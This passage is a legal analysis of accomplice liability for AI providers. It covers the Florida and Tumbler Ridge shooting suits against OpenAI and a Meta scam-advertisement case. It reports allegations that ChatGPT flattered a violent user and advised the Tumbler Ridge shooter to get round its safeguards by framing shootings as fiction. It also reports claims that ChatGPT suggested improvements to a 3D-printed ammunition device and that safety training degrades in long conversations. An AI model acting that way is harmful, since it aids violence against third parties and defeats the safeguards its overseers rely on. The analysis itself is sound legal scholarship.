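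The plaintiffs answer partly on that ground. Joshi says that the conversations taken together "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that Ikner was planning imminent harm. The plaintiffs don't allege that a human read them before the attack, and whether a company knows what its computers have stored is a question about knowledge. They also deny that ChatGPT merely supplied facts. Joshi describes a product that reasons and analyses, and both she and Mall say that it flattered the user and kept him talking. That is a fair description of some replies. An estimate of how the press would react to a hypothetical shooting is more than a fact someone could look up, though it is little practical help in carrying one out.

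Much of the rest concerns things OpenAI didn't do, such as flagging the conversations, suspending the account or calling the police. Under Taamneh's reasoning, these omissions don't count as assistance unless the company had a duty to act, so they fit better in the plaintiffs' negligence claims.

### "Available elsewhere"

Providers can also argue that the user could have found the same information in a library or with a search engine. This argument treats three separate questions as one: whether the crime required the help, how much the help added, and whether the model encouraged the user.

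A person who helps with a crime can be an accomplice even if the crime would have happened without the help. In State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally (1894), four brothers were riding after a man named Ross to kill him, and a relative of Ross's sent a telegram to warn him. Tally, an Alabama judge, telegraphed the operator not to deliver it, and the brothers killed Ross. The Alabama Supreme Court held that Tally was an accomplice even if Ross would have died anyway, because the help made the killing easier by taking away a chance of escape. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of English criminal law in Jogee. In Halberstam, too, the court held Hamilton liable for assisting Welch, though he could surely have kept his own books.

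A civil plaintiff has a little more to prove. The Restatement's commentary speaks of help that is "a substantial factor" in causing the tort, and damages compensate for harm the defendant had some part in. That is still much less than proving that the tort could not have happened without the help. Mall pleads that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. She doesn't need to show that, and it is hard to believe, because he was a student on the campus he asked about and Joshi says he got the guns from his stepmother.

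Whether help was substantial depends partly on how much it added to what this user would otherwise have found and used. A model can add a lot even when the information is already online, by saving hours of searching, combining scattered facts and explaining them to a beginner. It can also add almost nothing, and telling a student when their own student union is busy is a clear example. The attack began in the period that ChatGPT had described as busy, but a student could easily have picked that time unaided.

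The user's devices would provide the best evidence in a particular case. Browser history can show whether he had already found the information, and whether he searched again after the model answered. The logs can show whether he returned to an answer or acted on its details. Ikner's logs and movements may support either side. According to both complaints, he first tried a shotgun that ChatGPT had explained to him, it didn't fire, and he went back for a handgun. The plaintiffs would say that he was relying on the chatbot, and OpenAI could reply that the advice about the shotgun injured nobody. An expert could also easily run the same questions through an ordinary search engine and compare the results, although search engines now write AI answers of their own.

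Controlled trials measure how much a model helps a group of people. Researchers give one group of volunteers the internet and another the internet plus the model, then compare how well they do the same task. OpenAI ran such a trial on biological threats in early 2024, with 100 participants. Those who also had GPT-4 scored slightly higher on accuracy, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Even a trial of the model at issue would give only an average, and a jury has to decide how much one answer helped one user. A trial would be more useful against a provider that had measured a large effect and released the model anyway, because that provider would find it hard to call its help insignificant.

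Another useful measure is what people do after the model refuses them. An answer adds a good deal if most of them give up, but little if most get the same thing from a search engine a minute later. The providers' logs contain only part of this evidence, the refusals, and plaintiffs would have to request it in discovery.

### Refusals, partial answers and flattery

Section 876(b) covers encouragement as well as assistance, and the fact that a user could have found the same information elsewhere is no defense to a claim of encouragement. In Rael v. Cadena (1979), a New Mexico court held a bystander liable for a beating because he had shouted "Kill him!" and "Hit him more!" to the attacker, though he never touched the victim or gave the attacker any information he needed.

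Joshi makes the strongest allegation of this kind, that ChatGPT helped convince Ikner that violence can be necessary to bring about change. But none of the replies quoted in the complaint urges him to hurt anyone. Most of the flattery that Joshi and Mall describe came in conversations about homework, exercise, dating and his mental health. Being friendly to someone isn't encouragement to commit a crime, even if it makes him more confident. Some replies, including one about a shooting at the university, ended by offering more on the same subject. Those offers come closer to encouragement because they prolonged the conversation, though they offered more about public reaction.

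Mall argues that OpenAI controls how much ChatGPT flatters users, and cites the company's admission that an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The admission shows that engineers can adjust flattery, but not how ChatGPT treated Ikner, because OpenAI released that update about a week after the shooting. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes another suit, over a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The plaintiffs in that case and similar ones rely on product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Those claims avoid a difficulty with liability for encouragement, which requires the person who encourages to know that the act is wrongful. A model's warm tone isn't evidence that anyone at the company knew.

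A refusal gives no assistance, and it is some evidence that the provider was unwilling to take part. OpenAI relies on this in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where the plaintiffs allege aiding and abetting. In its motion to dismiss, filed on 7 December 2026, the company said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI also cites a message in which the shooter complained about newer versions of ChatGPT after a run of "safe completions", replies that give the harmless part of an answer and withhold the rest.

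Those figures support the company on encouragement, because a model that refused a user 1,800 times was not urging her on. They are less helpful on assistance, where a court has to look at the replies that did answer her. One detailed answer could be substantial assistance even after a thousand refusals, and a later refusal doesn't take back what the model has already supplied. The number of refusals also raises the question of why she still had an account.

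Partial answers should also be judged by what they gave the user. Both Florida complaints describe a reply that warned Ikner that something he proposed to do with a gun was dangerous, then mentioned a product that might make it possible. The warning protected only Ikner. By contrast, a reply that explains in general terms why something is illegal or dangerous, without giving the method, gives a criminal nothing to use.

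Long conversations make this harder to assess. Mall quotes OpenAI's statement that over many messages "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly offer a suicidal user a hotline at first but later give a harmful answer. If the same happens with violent users, the most helpful replies will tend to come late, after the user has revealed the most. In Ikner's case, the plaintiffs say he asked his last questions on the day of the attack, but they disagree about where he was. According to Joshi, he asked about the shotgun after parking beside the student union, while according to Mall, he logged off in a garage some minutes earlier.

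## Knowledge

Under Taamneh's sliding scale, strong proof of help can make up for weak proof of knowledge, but a provider that knew nothing is not an accomplice, however much its model contributed. The two groups of shooting cases against OpenAI differ most on knowledge. In Florida, Law360 reports, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. It can't make quite the same argument about Tumbler Ridge, because its employees reviewed the shooter's account eight months before she killed eight people.

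Whether a company "knew" depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's, what that person had to know, and whether they knew it when the model assisted the user.

### Kinds of knowledge

People have actual knowledge of a fact if they are aware of it. They have constructive knowledge if they should have found it out, in which case the law treats them as though they had. Constructive knowledge is enough for a libel claim against a bookseller who had reason to know that a book was libellous, but it usually isn't enough for an accomplice claim. In Casey v. U.S. Bank (2005), a leading California decision, managers had looted their own companies, and the companies' bankruptcy trustee alleged that the banks had ignored obvious warning signs and even let the managers carry cash out in unmarked duffel bags. The court held that these allegations were insufficient because the banks had to know of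 the particular wrong they were helping with, not just that something illegal was going on.

A company has general knowledge if it knows that some customers do wrong, and specific knowledge if it knows of a particular customer's wrongdoing. In Tiffany v. eBay (2010), a trademark case, the jeweller showed that much of the "Tiffany" silver on eBay was counterfeit, and eBay was well aware of the problem. The Second Circuit still ruled for eBay, because eBay did not know which listings were fake and removed those that Tiffany reported. Every provider of a popular model knows in general that some users misuse it, so a knowledge requirement that could be met by general knowledge would protect none of them.

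Specific knowledge doesn't have to include the details, since Linda Hamilton was liable in Halberstam without knowing of the fatal break-in. But the court required a helper to be generally aware of her role in the wrongdoing when she gives the help.

Wilful blindness is the main substitute for actual knowledge. The Supreme Court defined it in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), where Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. Pentalpha bought its sample abroad, where the fryers carried no American patent markings, and asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent. The Court held that defendants are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Negligence is not enough, and neither is recklessness,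 which means knowing of a substantial risk and going ahead. Although the case concerned patents, the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, and lower courts apply the test widely.

Both parts of the test are hard to meet for a service with millions of users. A provider may suspect that one in a thousand requests for investment copy comes from a fraudster without believing that any particular request probably does. A manager who told staff not to open a conversation that software had marked as probable attack planning would be much closer to Pentalpha's position.

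### How a company comes to know something

Courts attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. If a reviewer at an AI company reads a user's plan as part of the job, the company generally knows of the plan, even if the reviewer tells nobody.

It is less clear whether a court can add together what several employees know. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The First Circuit approved an instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. It reasoned that companies divide up their work and shouldn't gain an excuse by doing so. But in 2010 the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar instruction in a fraud case against a government contractor, because a jury could infer a guilty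 state of mind from pieces of knowledge that were innocent on their own. At an AI company, one reviewer might see a user's questions about a gun while another sees the same user's messages about a school. Pooling their knowledge would help a plaintiff, but it wouldn't help if no employee had seen either.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, not as an agent. The usual rule for attributing an employee's knowledge to a company therefore doesn't extend to information that only computers have handled.

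In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when a program acts without human supervision. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had caused B2C2's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange argued that B2C2 must have known the other side was mistaken. No one at B2C2 had been watching the trades. The majority looked instead at what the programmer had known and intended, mainly when writing the program, and ruled for B2C2. The judges stressed that the program always gave the same result for the same input, which a chatbot usually doesn't. If courts applied this approach to a chatbot anyway, they would look at what the developers knew when they trained and released it, which would be general knowledge rather than knowledge of a particular user's request.

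### Six moments

A provider might acquire knowledge at six points, and the earlier ones rarely meet the specific-knowledge standard.

1. **Before release.** Testing and experience tell a provider that some people will ask for scams or nude pictures of real women. This is general knowledge, which failed in Tiffany. The exception is a service with almost no innocent uses, such as an app that only undresses people in photographs, because knowing what the app does is nearly the same as knowing what each customer is doing.

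2. **Receipt of the prompt.** The provider's servers now hold the specific request, but no person has seen it. Bouck is the main authority for treating this as possible knowledge.

3. **An automated flag.** Software has singled out one account, which makes the information specific. A flag expresses a probability, though, and OpenAI cautions that automated systems can pick up signals without fully capturing intent. A flag that nobody opens is comparable to an unopened letter. American commercial law treats an organisation as having notice of a message once it would have reached the right employee through reasonable internal routines, but that is constructive knowledge. Deliberately leaving the flags unread could be wilful blindness.

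4. **Human review.** This is the first point at which the company clearly has actual knowledge. What it knows depends on what the reviewer reads.

5. **A victim's notice.** A complaint can identify a particular output, and one that comes with evidence will usually give the company specific knowledge. It arrives after the model has produced the output, however, so it can't make the earlier help knowing. It matters for anything the provider does next, including keeping the picture online.

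6. **Repetition after notice.** If the provider knows of a wrong and its model then helps with the same wrong again, the knowledge and the help coincide. This is the strongest position for a plaintiff.

How useful a notice is depends on which fact the provider lacked. In the sexual image example, that fact was whether the woman consented. Once she tells the provider that she has not, that information applies to every later user who uploads her photograph. Similarly, a celebrity can tell a provider that they endorse no investments. Nobody can give such a notice about the attack question, because the missing fact is one user's private intention.

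### Bouck on knowledge

Before letting the investors' claim for aiding and abetting fraud proceed in March 2026, Judge Seeborg had to decide whether they had adequately alleged that Meta knew of the fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces that part of the opinion, which describes two ways Meta might have found out.

The first was Meta's review of advertisements before they ran. Seeborg accepted that passing a routine review doesn't normally show knowledge, and that courts in financial fraud cases have often wanted extra information linking the defendant to the fraudster. He required none here because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous". One showed a Bank of America strategist offering free stock tips on WhatsApp on behalf of "AI Investment", and daily returns roughly three to four times what American shares earn in an average year. If a jury found that such an advertisement had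 passed Meta's review, it could infer that Meta had actual knowledge.

Meta replied that its review relied heavily on automated technology and could miss violations. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance because "it tasked some software program with doing the first pass".

The second way Meta may have learned of the fraud was earlier and more novel. Seeborg wrote that there was at least a question of fact about whether Meta learned of it when a scammer asked its generative tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns.

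An absurd advertisement is good evidence that anyone who looked at it knew it was a fraud, but not that anyone looked. Seeborg also wrote that a cursory look would "warrant suspicion", which is less than the actual knowledge California requires. He may have been right to let the case continue, since the investors had not yet seen Meta's records and could not say who reviewed what. The point about software is more convincing as a reason to allow discovery than as a rule that a company knows whatever its computers process. The suit was dismissed under SLUSA in June, so no jury will test either theory in that case unless an appeal revives it.

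### Whether processing a prompt is knowledge

A plaintiff suing over the scam advertisement would want to extend Seeborg's second theory to a general chatbot. The best argument for doing so is a comparison between the chatbot and the staff it replaces. A copywriter at an agency who received that brief would know it was fraudulent, and so would the agency. It seems wrong that the agency could avoid knowing this, and still write the same advertisement for the same client, just by replacing the copywriter with a model.

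A language model also does much more with a request than older software did. A telephone exchange transmits threats and birthday greetings alike, while providers train their models to respond to them differently. Some models also write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. If the logs showed that a model had labeled a request a probable scam and then written the advertisement, the provider would have trouble arguing that this was irrelevant to what it knew.

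The counterargument is that the law attributes a person's knowledge to a company, and no person at the provider knows of the request. If processing a request counted as knowing its contents, a provider would know everything its users type. Specific knowledge would then exist in every case, and providers would be liable for whatever a jury later thought a request had revealed. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court was trying to avoid roughly that result for platforms.

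OpenAI cites ChatGPT's refusals in its defence over Tumbler Ridge, but under the processing theory a plaintiff could also present each refusal as an occasion when the company recognised danger. A provider with no safeguards would have no refusals for a plaintiff to use in this way.

It also helped the investors that Meta's tool writes advertisements, which Meta then shows to the public. There are few innocent reasons to ask such a tool for an advertisement promising an impossible return, but someone might ask a chatbot for the same text to train bank staff or to write a satire.

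The objections seem stronger for a general chatbot. How the model handled a request can still be useful evidence, for instance that managers who saw reports of flagged scams chose not to read them, but the court is then examining what the managers knew. The dispute doesn't affect the attack question, because its words would not have alerted a human reader either.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

In Tumbler Ridge, by contrast, people read some of the user's conversations. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

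Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

The plaintiffs give a different account of the June decision. One of the first suits, brought on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely injured, alleges that the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs say that the reviewers found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes a further allegation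 in the 30 complaints from September, that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, or a subordinate overruled the reviewers. The complaints also allege that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified the decision. They make these claims "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe them but lack direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part, and said that the investigators report to Kwon.

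British Columbia sued in the same federal court in San Francisco in September, mainly over the failure to notify the police. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegations that the company's leaders rejected the review team's advice and that one phone call could have prevented the killings. No court has tested any of these allegations.

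If the plaintiffs can prove what they say about the reviewers, the reviewers' knowledge would count as OpenAI's, because they were doing their jobs. OpenAI could answer that a company whose employees disagree doesn't "know" whatever the most worried of them believed. That is a fair point about the reviewers' prediction, but it doesn't apply to the contents of the conversations, which everyone involved in the decision presumably saw.

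OpenAI's threshold also isn't the legal test. A gun seller who knows that a customer plans to commit murder next year has knowledge today. A threat can be credible without being imminent, so the reviewers' alleged view and the company's stated reason could both be accurate. O'Leary adds that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, partly because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the same account to the police. The plaintiffs will want a jury to see that statement, but OpenAI may argue that it is covered by the federal rules of evidence, which generally exclude later safety improvements as proof of fault.

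### The aiding and abetting claim

Most of the argument in these cases concerns whether OpenAI had to warn the police, which is a question for negligence law. The plaintiffs represented by Jay Edelson's firm also bring a separate claim for aiding and abetting a mass shooting. Under the rule that California courts follow, they need to establish three things:

- Van Rootselaar committed a tort against them, which nobody is likely to dispute.
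- OpenAI knew that her conduct was wrongful. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the June flag and the reviewers' alleged conclusion.
- OpenAI gave her substantial assistance or encouragement, which has to come chiefly from ChatGPT's replies and not from the company's silence.

Halberstam requires awareness at the time of the assistance, and the timing here makes it hard to satisfy the second and third elements together. According to OpenAI, no one had read the conversations on her first account when the replies were sent, and the company closed the account once staff had read them. OpenAI didn't know she was back when she received replies on the second account. It therefore had knowledge in June but gave no help then, and it gave any later help without knowing whom it was helping.

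The plaintiffs could respond that OpenAI knew this particular person was dangerous and could easily open another account, so it still knew of her plans after closing the first. That is a reasonable argument about her plans, but OpenAI would not have known that it was assisting her. The plaintiffs could also argue wilful blindness, but they would need evidence that someone at the company suspected she had returned and avoided checking. The failure of a detection system is evidence against wilful blindness, unless the evidence shows that OpenAI weakened the system on purpose.

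Their best chance is probably to find a period when the company had the knowledge while it was still providing the help. Evidence that staff kept the first account open for days after reading the conversations, or that a flag on the second account reached a reviewer, would largely solve the timing problem. The claim against Altman personally needs the same proof about his own knowledge, because a company's knowledge is not automatically attributed to its chief executive.

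On 18 November 2026, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. They argue that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had invoked a California rule that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. The defendants replied that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI had earlier argued that the cases belong in British Columbia.

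The chat logs could settle much of this. OpenAI wanted to keep them sealed, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered them released on 8 December, with narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found a blanket seal especially inappropriate when the press had already published much of the material. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law protecting stored electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. Her order did not decide what OpenAI knew.

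Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fiction. It also reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements. If those reports are accurate, the assistance was far more concrete than anything in the Florida complaints. For the knowledge element, the dates of the replies matter more than their content. A reply that OpenAI's reviewers read in June 2025 is evidence of what the company knew, but a reply on her second account may show only what the model did.

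### Penalising the companies that monitor

OpenAI learned about Van Rootselaar because it scans conversations and pays people to read the ones its software flags. If a provider did neither, a plaintiff would have no reviewers' warnings to cite. A rule based on knowledge therefore exposes the more careful company to liability and may discourage others from monitoring conversations. The Prodigy ruling created the same incentive for online forums.

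Plaintiffs often reply that wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, since a company can't escape liability by refusing to look. This argument works only in extreme cases. Under Global-Tech, the company must already believe that a particular fact is probably true, and a provider that never scans anything has no beliefs about any particular user. A decision not to build a monitoring system is at most reckless. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes routing the conversations of users "who are planning to harm others" to a small team with the power to ban them. A company that built such a system and then told the team to stop reading would face a much greater risk of liability than one that never built it, so the original objection remains.

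Negligence gives a better answer because the test is what a reasonable provider would have done. Failing to monitor can therefore itself be the fault, and a careless company can't benefit from its ignorance. But the plaintiff then has to show that the provider owed a duty to strangers whom a user might hurt, which is the point OpenAI mainly disputes in these cases.

Accomplice law is also less harsh on monitoring than the objection suggests, because it punishes a company that knows and keeps helping. A provider that reads a flagged conversation and closes the account has stopped helping, and OpenAI's best defence to the aiding and abetting claim depends on its having done so. A cautious lawyer still has reason to advise against looking too closely at borderline cases, because reviewers might leave an account open and turn out to be wrong.

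Monitoring can also expose providers to lawsuits. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who say that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside contractors read users' conversations. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the danger of leaving threat reporting to the companies instead of requiring it. Congress already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but the statute doesn't require them to search for it, so a service can avoid the duty to report by not looking.

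### California's AB 621

California has adopted a lower standard of fault for sexual deepfakes. An older state law let a person shown in such material sue whoever created and deliberately disclosed it without consent. AB 621, passed in 2025, also allows claims against anyone who knowingly facilitates that conduct or recklessly aids or abets it. Recklessness is much easier to prove than the actual knowledge that Casey requires. A company that knew thousands of users were making nude images of strangers and left the feature on might not know of the plaintiff's picture, but a jury could well find that it had disregarded an obvious risk. The lower standard also gives a provider less reason to avoid learning what its users do, because ignorance of the individual case is no longer a complete defense.

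The law covers services whose primary purpose is to make sexual deepfakes, and the businesses that keep those services running. If such a business receives evidence that it is supplying one of these services and doesn't stop within 30 days, a court will presume that it broke the law, so the victim doesn't have to prove the supplier's state of mind.

Grok is a general chatbot, so the presumption probably wouldn't help the San José plaintiffs against xAI's own service, and they would still have to prove knowledge or recklessness. The presumption could matter for apps that other developers build on a provider's model. A provider that hosts the model can cut off a nudification app within 30 days of a complaint. If the app's developer has already downloaded the model, the provider can't cut off access, and it is unclear what it would have to do to stop.

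## Purpose

Under California's AB 621, a victim can win by proving recklessness, but prosecutors in criminal cases usually have to prove more. In most American courts, an accomplice must have wanted the crime to happen, and a supplier who merely knew about it may not be guilty. Hardly any provider wants its users to shoot people or defraud investors, so providers' criminal liability depends largely on how strictly courts apply that requirement and what they accept as proof.

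### The supplier who knows and doesn't care

Judges have disagreed since at least the 1930s about whether merchants are accomplices if they sell to a customer they know is planning a crime but have no stake in the crime themselves.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Peoni had sold counterfeit notes in the Bronx to Regno, who resold them to Dorsey. Officers arrested Dorsey trying to pass them in Brooklyn. All three men knew the notes were false. Prosecutors argued that Peoni was an accessory to Dorsey's possession because he must have expected Regno to resell them. Judge Learned Hand accepted that an innocent buyer of Dorsey's notes could sue Peoni, because civil law makes people answer for the natural consequences of their acts. But he wrote that a criminal accessory must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Peoni had no interest in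 who held the notes after Regno, so the court reversed his conviction. The Supreme Court adopted Hand's wording in *Nye & Nissen v. United States* (1949).

Judge John Parker of the Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in Backun v. United States (1940). He reasoned that someone who sells a gun, knowing that the buyer means to commit murder, could hardly escape conviction by showing that the buyer paid full price. The example is strong because the seller could prevent a death by refusing one sale. Hand's rule is also attractive, because ordinary trade becomes difficult if every shopkeeper who learns something bad about a customer risks prosecution for serving them.

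In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy. It didn't consider the government's argument that knowing sellers were aiders and abettors. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler that had sold a doctor in a small South Carolina town more than 300 times the morphine a normal practice would need, promoted bulk sales, and ignored repeated warnings. The justices thought this went beyond indifference. They also distinguished restricted drugs from ordinary goods such as sugar, because a seller of morphine is more likely to know that an enormous order is for illegal use.

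The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, follows Hand's view. Under section 2.06, an accomplice must act with "the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. An early draft would also have covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the Institute's members rejected that provision after a debate in which Hand opposed it. New York compromised by creating a lesser crime, criminal facilitation, for people who provide the means for a crime to someone they believe probably intends to commit one.

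*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) kept the intent requirement for accomplices but allowed advance knowledge to satisfy it when the defendant actively participates in the crime. Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana sale that ended in gunfire, and prosecutors couldn't be sure who had fired. Justice Kagan held for the Supreme Court that they could convict him of aiding a gun offence if he actively participated in the drug deal and knew that a confederate would carry a gun early enough to walk away. She treated this as a form of intent, because someone who goes ahead with a crime while knowing what it involves has chosen all of it. But a footnote set aside the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use the weapon. An AI provider resembles that owner much more than it resembles Rosemond, so the Court left open the question most relevant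 to providers, which is whether knowledge is enough for someone who only supplies the means.

### Lauria's answering service

State courts have had to decide what a jury may infer about a supplier's purpose when the supplier knows of a crime but has not said whether it wants the crime to happen. The most useful guide is the California Court of Appeal's 1967 decision in *People v. Lauria*.

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service. A policewoman signed up and hinted that she was a prostitute, and the office manager assured her the service was discreet. After his arrest, Lauria said only nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes and a competitor had 60 or 70. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he said. He knew about one of them, Terry, because he had used her services, and he knew she paid for 500 calls a month. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution.

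The court had no doubt that Lauria knew, and still upheld the dismissal of the charge, because prosecutors also had to prove that he intended to further the prostitution. It would have inferred that intent from knowledge combined with any of these facts:

- The supplier has a stake in the crime, for example by charging criminals inflated prices.
- The goods or services have no legitimate use. The court's examples included marked cards and a directory that consisted almost entirely of prostitutes' advertisements.
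- The volume of business is far too large for any lawful purpose, as in Direct Sales, or illegal customers make up a high proportion of the total.

Lauria charged standard rates for a service that nurses and photographic models also used, and there was no sign of unusual volume. The court added that a very serious crime might justify inferring purpose from knowledge alone, so an answering service that knowingly carried calls for kidnappers collecting a ransom might be guilty. Prostitution was a misdemeanour, so the court didn't have to settle the rule for felonies.

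This is one state appeals court's view of conspiracy, which also requires an agreement, and juries may decline to draw an inference that a court permits. It is still the clearest list of the facts that distinguish a supplier who tolerates a customer's crime from one who is committed to it.

### Three AI products

A general chatbot has obvious legitimate uses, and its provider normally charges a fraudster the same as a student. Criminal use is probably a small share of its business even if the number of abusive requests is enormous, and *Lauria* concerns proportions. All three facts favour the provider. Prosecutors might instead rely on the chatbot's replies, because the court thought the simplest proof of intent was a supplier's own advice on how to use the goods illegally. In the companion case, *People v. Roy*, an answering-service operator had put two supposed prostitutes in touch with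 each other. A chatbot that explains how to commit a fraud seems to give that sort of advice. But the court had in mind words "from the lips of the supplier himself", and a generated reply doesn't show what anyone at the company intended.

For the attack question, the crime could be serious enough that purpose hardly matters. Under the reasoning in Lauria, a company that knew a user was planning a mass shooting and kept answering questions about it could be convicted on knowledge alone, so a provider's main defence is that it didn't know about the plan.

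An app sold for undressing people in photographs fails on almost every point. The seller might say that customers can upload pictures of themselves or a consenting partner, but a jury could reasonably doubt that many people pay for that, especially if the advertisements show strangers or classmates. The seller's business is serving unlawful use, and it earns money from each picture sold. States grade offences involving sexual deepfakes differently, so whether the crime counts as serious varies.

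An image tool marketed for its permissiveness is much harder to classify. Adults can lawfully make sexual pictures of invented people, so "no filters" may advertise nothing illegal. A slogan inviting users to undress real women would be different. The proportion of unlawful pictures in a tool's output could help a prosecutor, but only if the count separates them from lawful ones. The studies of Grok's output in January 2026, for example, counted both together.

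### Mexico and the gun makers

In Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025), the Supreme Court considered Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers smuggled to drug cartels. A 2005 federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, but not if the maker knowingly broke a gun law, which includes aiding someone else's illegal sale. Mexico alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to impose controls on those dealers, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to cartels.

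The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Kagan, again writing for the Court, accepted that they probably knew some dealers sold guns illegally. But Mexico hadn't identified any particular criminal sale they had assisted. Most of the manufacturers sold to distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico hadn't explained how they would know which dealers were breaking the law. The manufacturers treated rogue dealers no better than honest ones. Their failure to police dealers was inaction, and their military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names also appealed to lawful customers. Kagan concluded that all of this showed indifference at most. She repeated Hand's test from Peoni and contrasted the gun makers with the wholesaler in Direct Sales.

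A provider that knows its model writes some scam advertisements, and could refuse more of them, is in roughly the manufacturers' position. Plaintiffs can distinguish a provider that hosts its own chatbot, because it deals directly with the person who commits the wrong and its records can identify a particular account. A provider that licenses its model to app developers looks more like a gun maker with dealers. But if a complaint named one developer's undressing app and the provider then renewed that developer's contract at a higher price, the case would begin to resemble Direct Sales.

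### Grokster and Cox

Copyright law produced the most detailed rules on proving that a technology company wanted its users to break the law. In Sony v. Universal (1984), film studios sued over the Betamax video recorder, and the Supreme Court refused to infer fault merely from selling a machine that was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In MGM v. Grokster (2005), Grokster and StreamCast had given away file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films. The Court held that a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results.

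In MGM v. Grokster, the Supreme Court pointed to three kinds of evidence that Grokster and StreamCast intended their users to infringe copyright. The companies had pursued former users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for infringement. Neither had tried to develop filters for infringing material. Both earned advertising revenue that grew as people copied more files. The Court noted that neither the lack of filters nor the advertising revenue would have been enough without other evidence of intent.

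In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment, which concerned an internet provider whose subscribers downloaded music illegally. Kirkland & Ellis' *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony* (2026) recounts that Cox waited for 13 infringement notices before terminating an account. Over two years it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it learned of.

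Justice Thomas's majority opinion reversed the verdict. To be contributorily liable for a user's copyright infringement, a provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a plaintiff can prove that intent in only two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, for example by promoting the service for that use.
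- The service is "tailored to that infringement", meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Continuing to serve a particular subscriber while knowing that the subscriber will infringe is not enough to establish purpose. This knowledge is more specific than the general knowledge that was insufficient in Tiffany's case against eBay, because the music companies had sent notices about specific accounts. However, Thomas pointed out that a notice identified only a connection, which a whole household or library might share.

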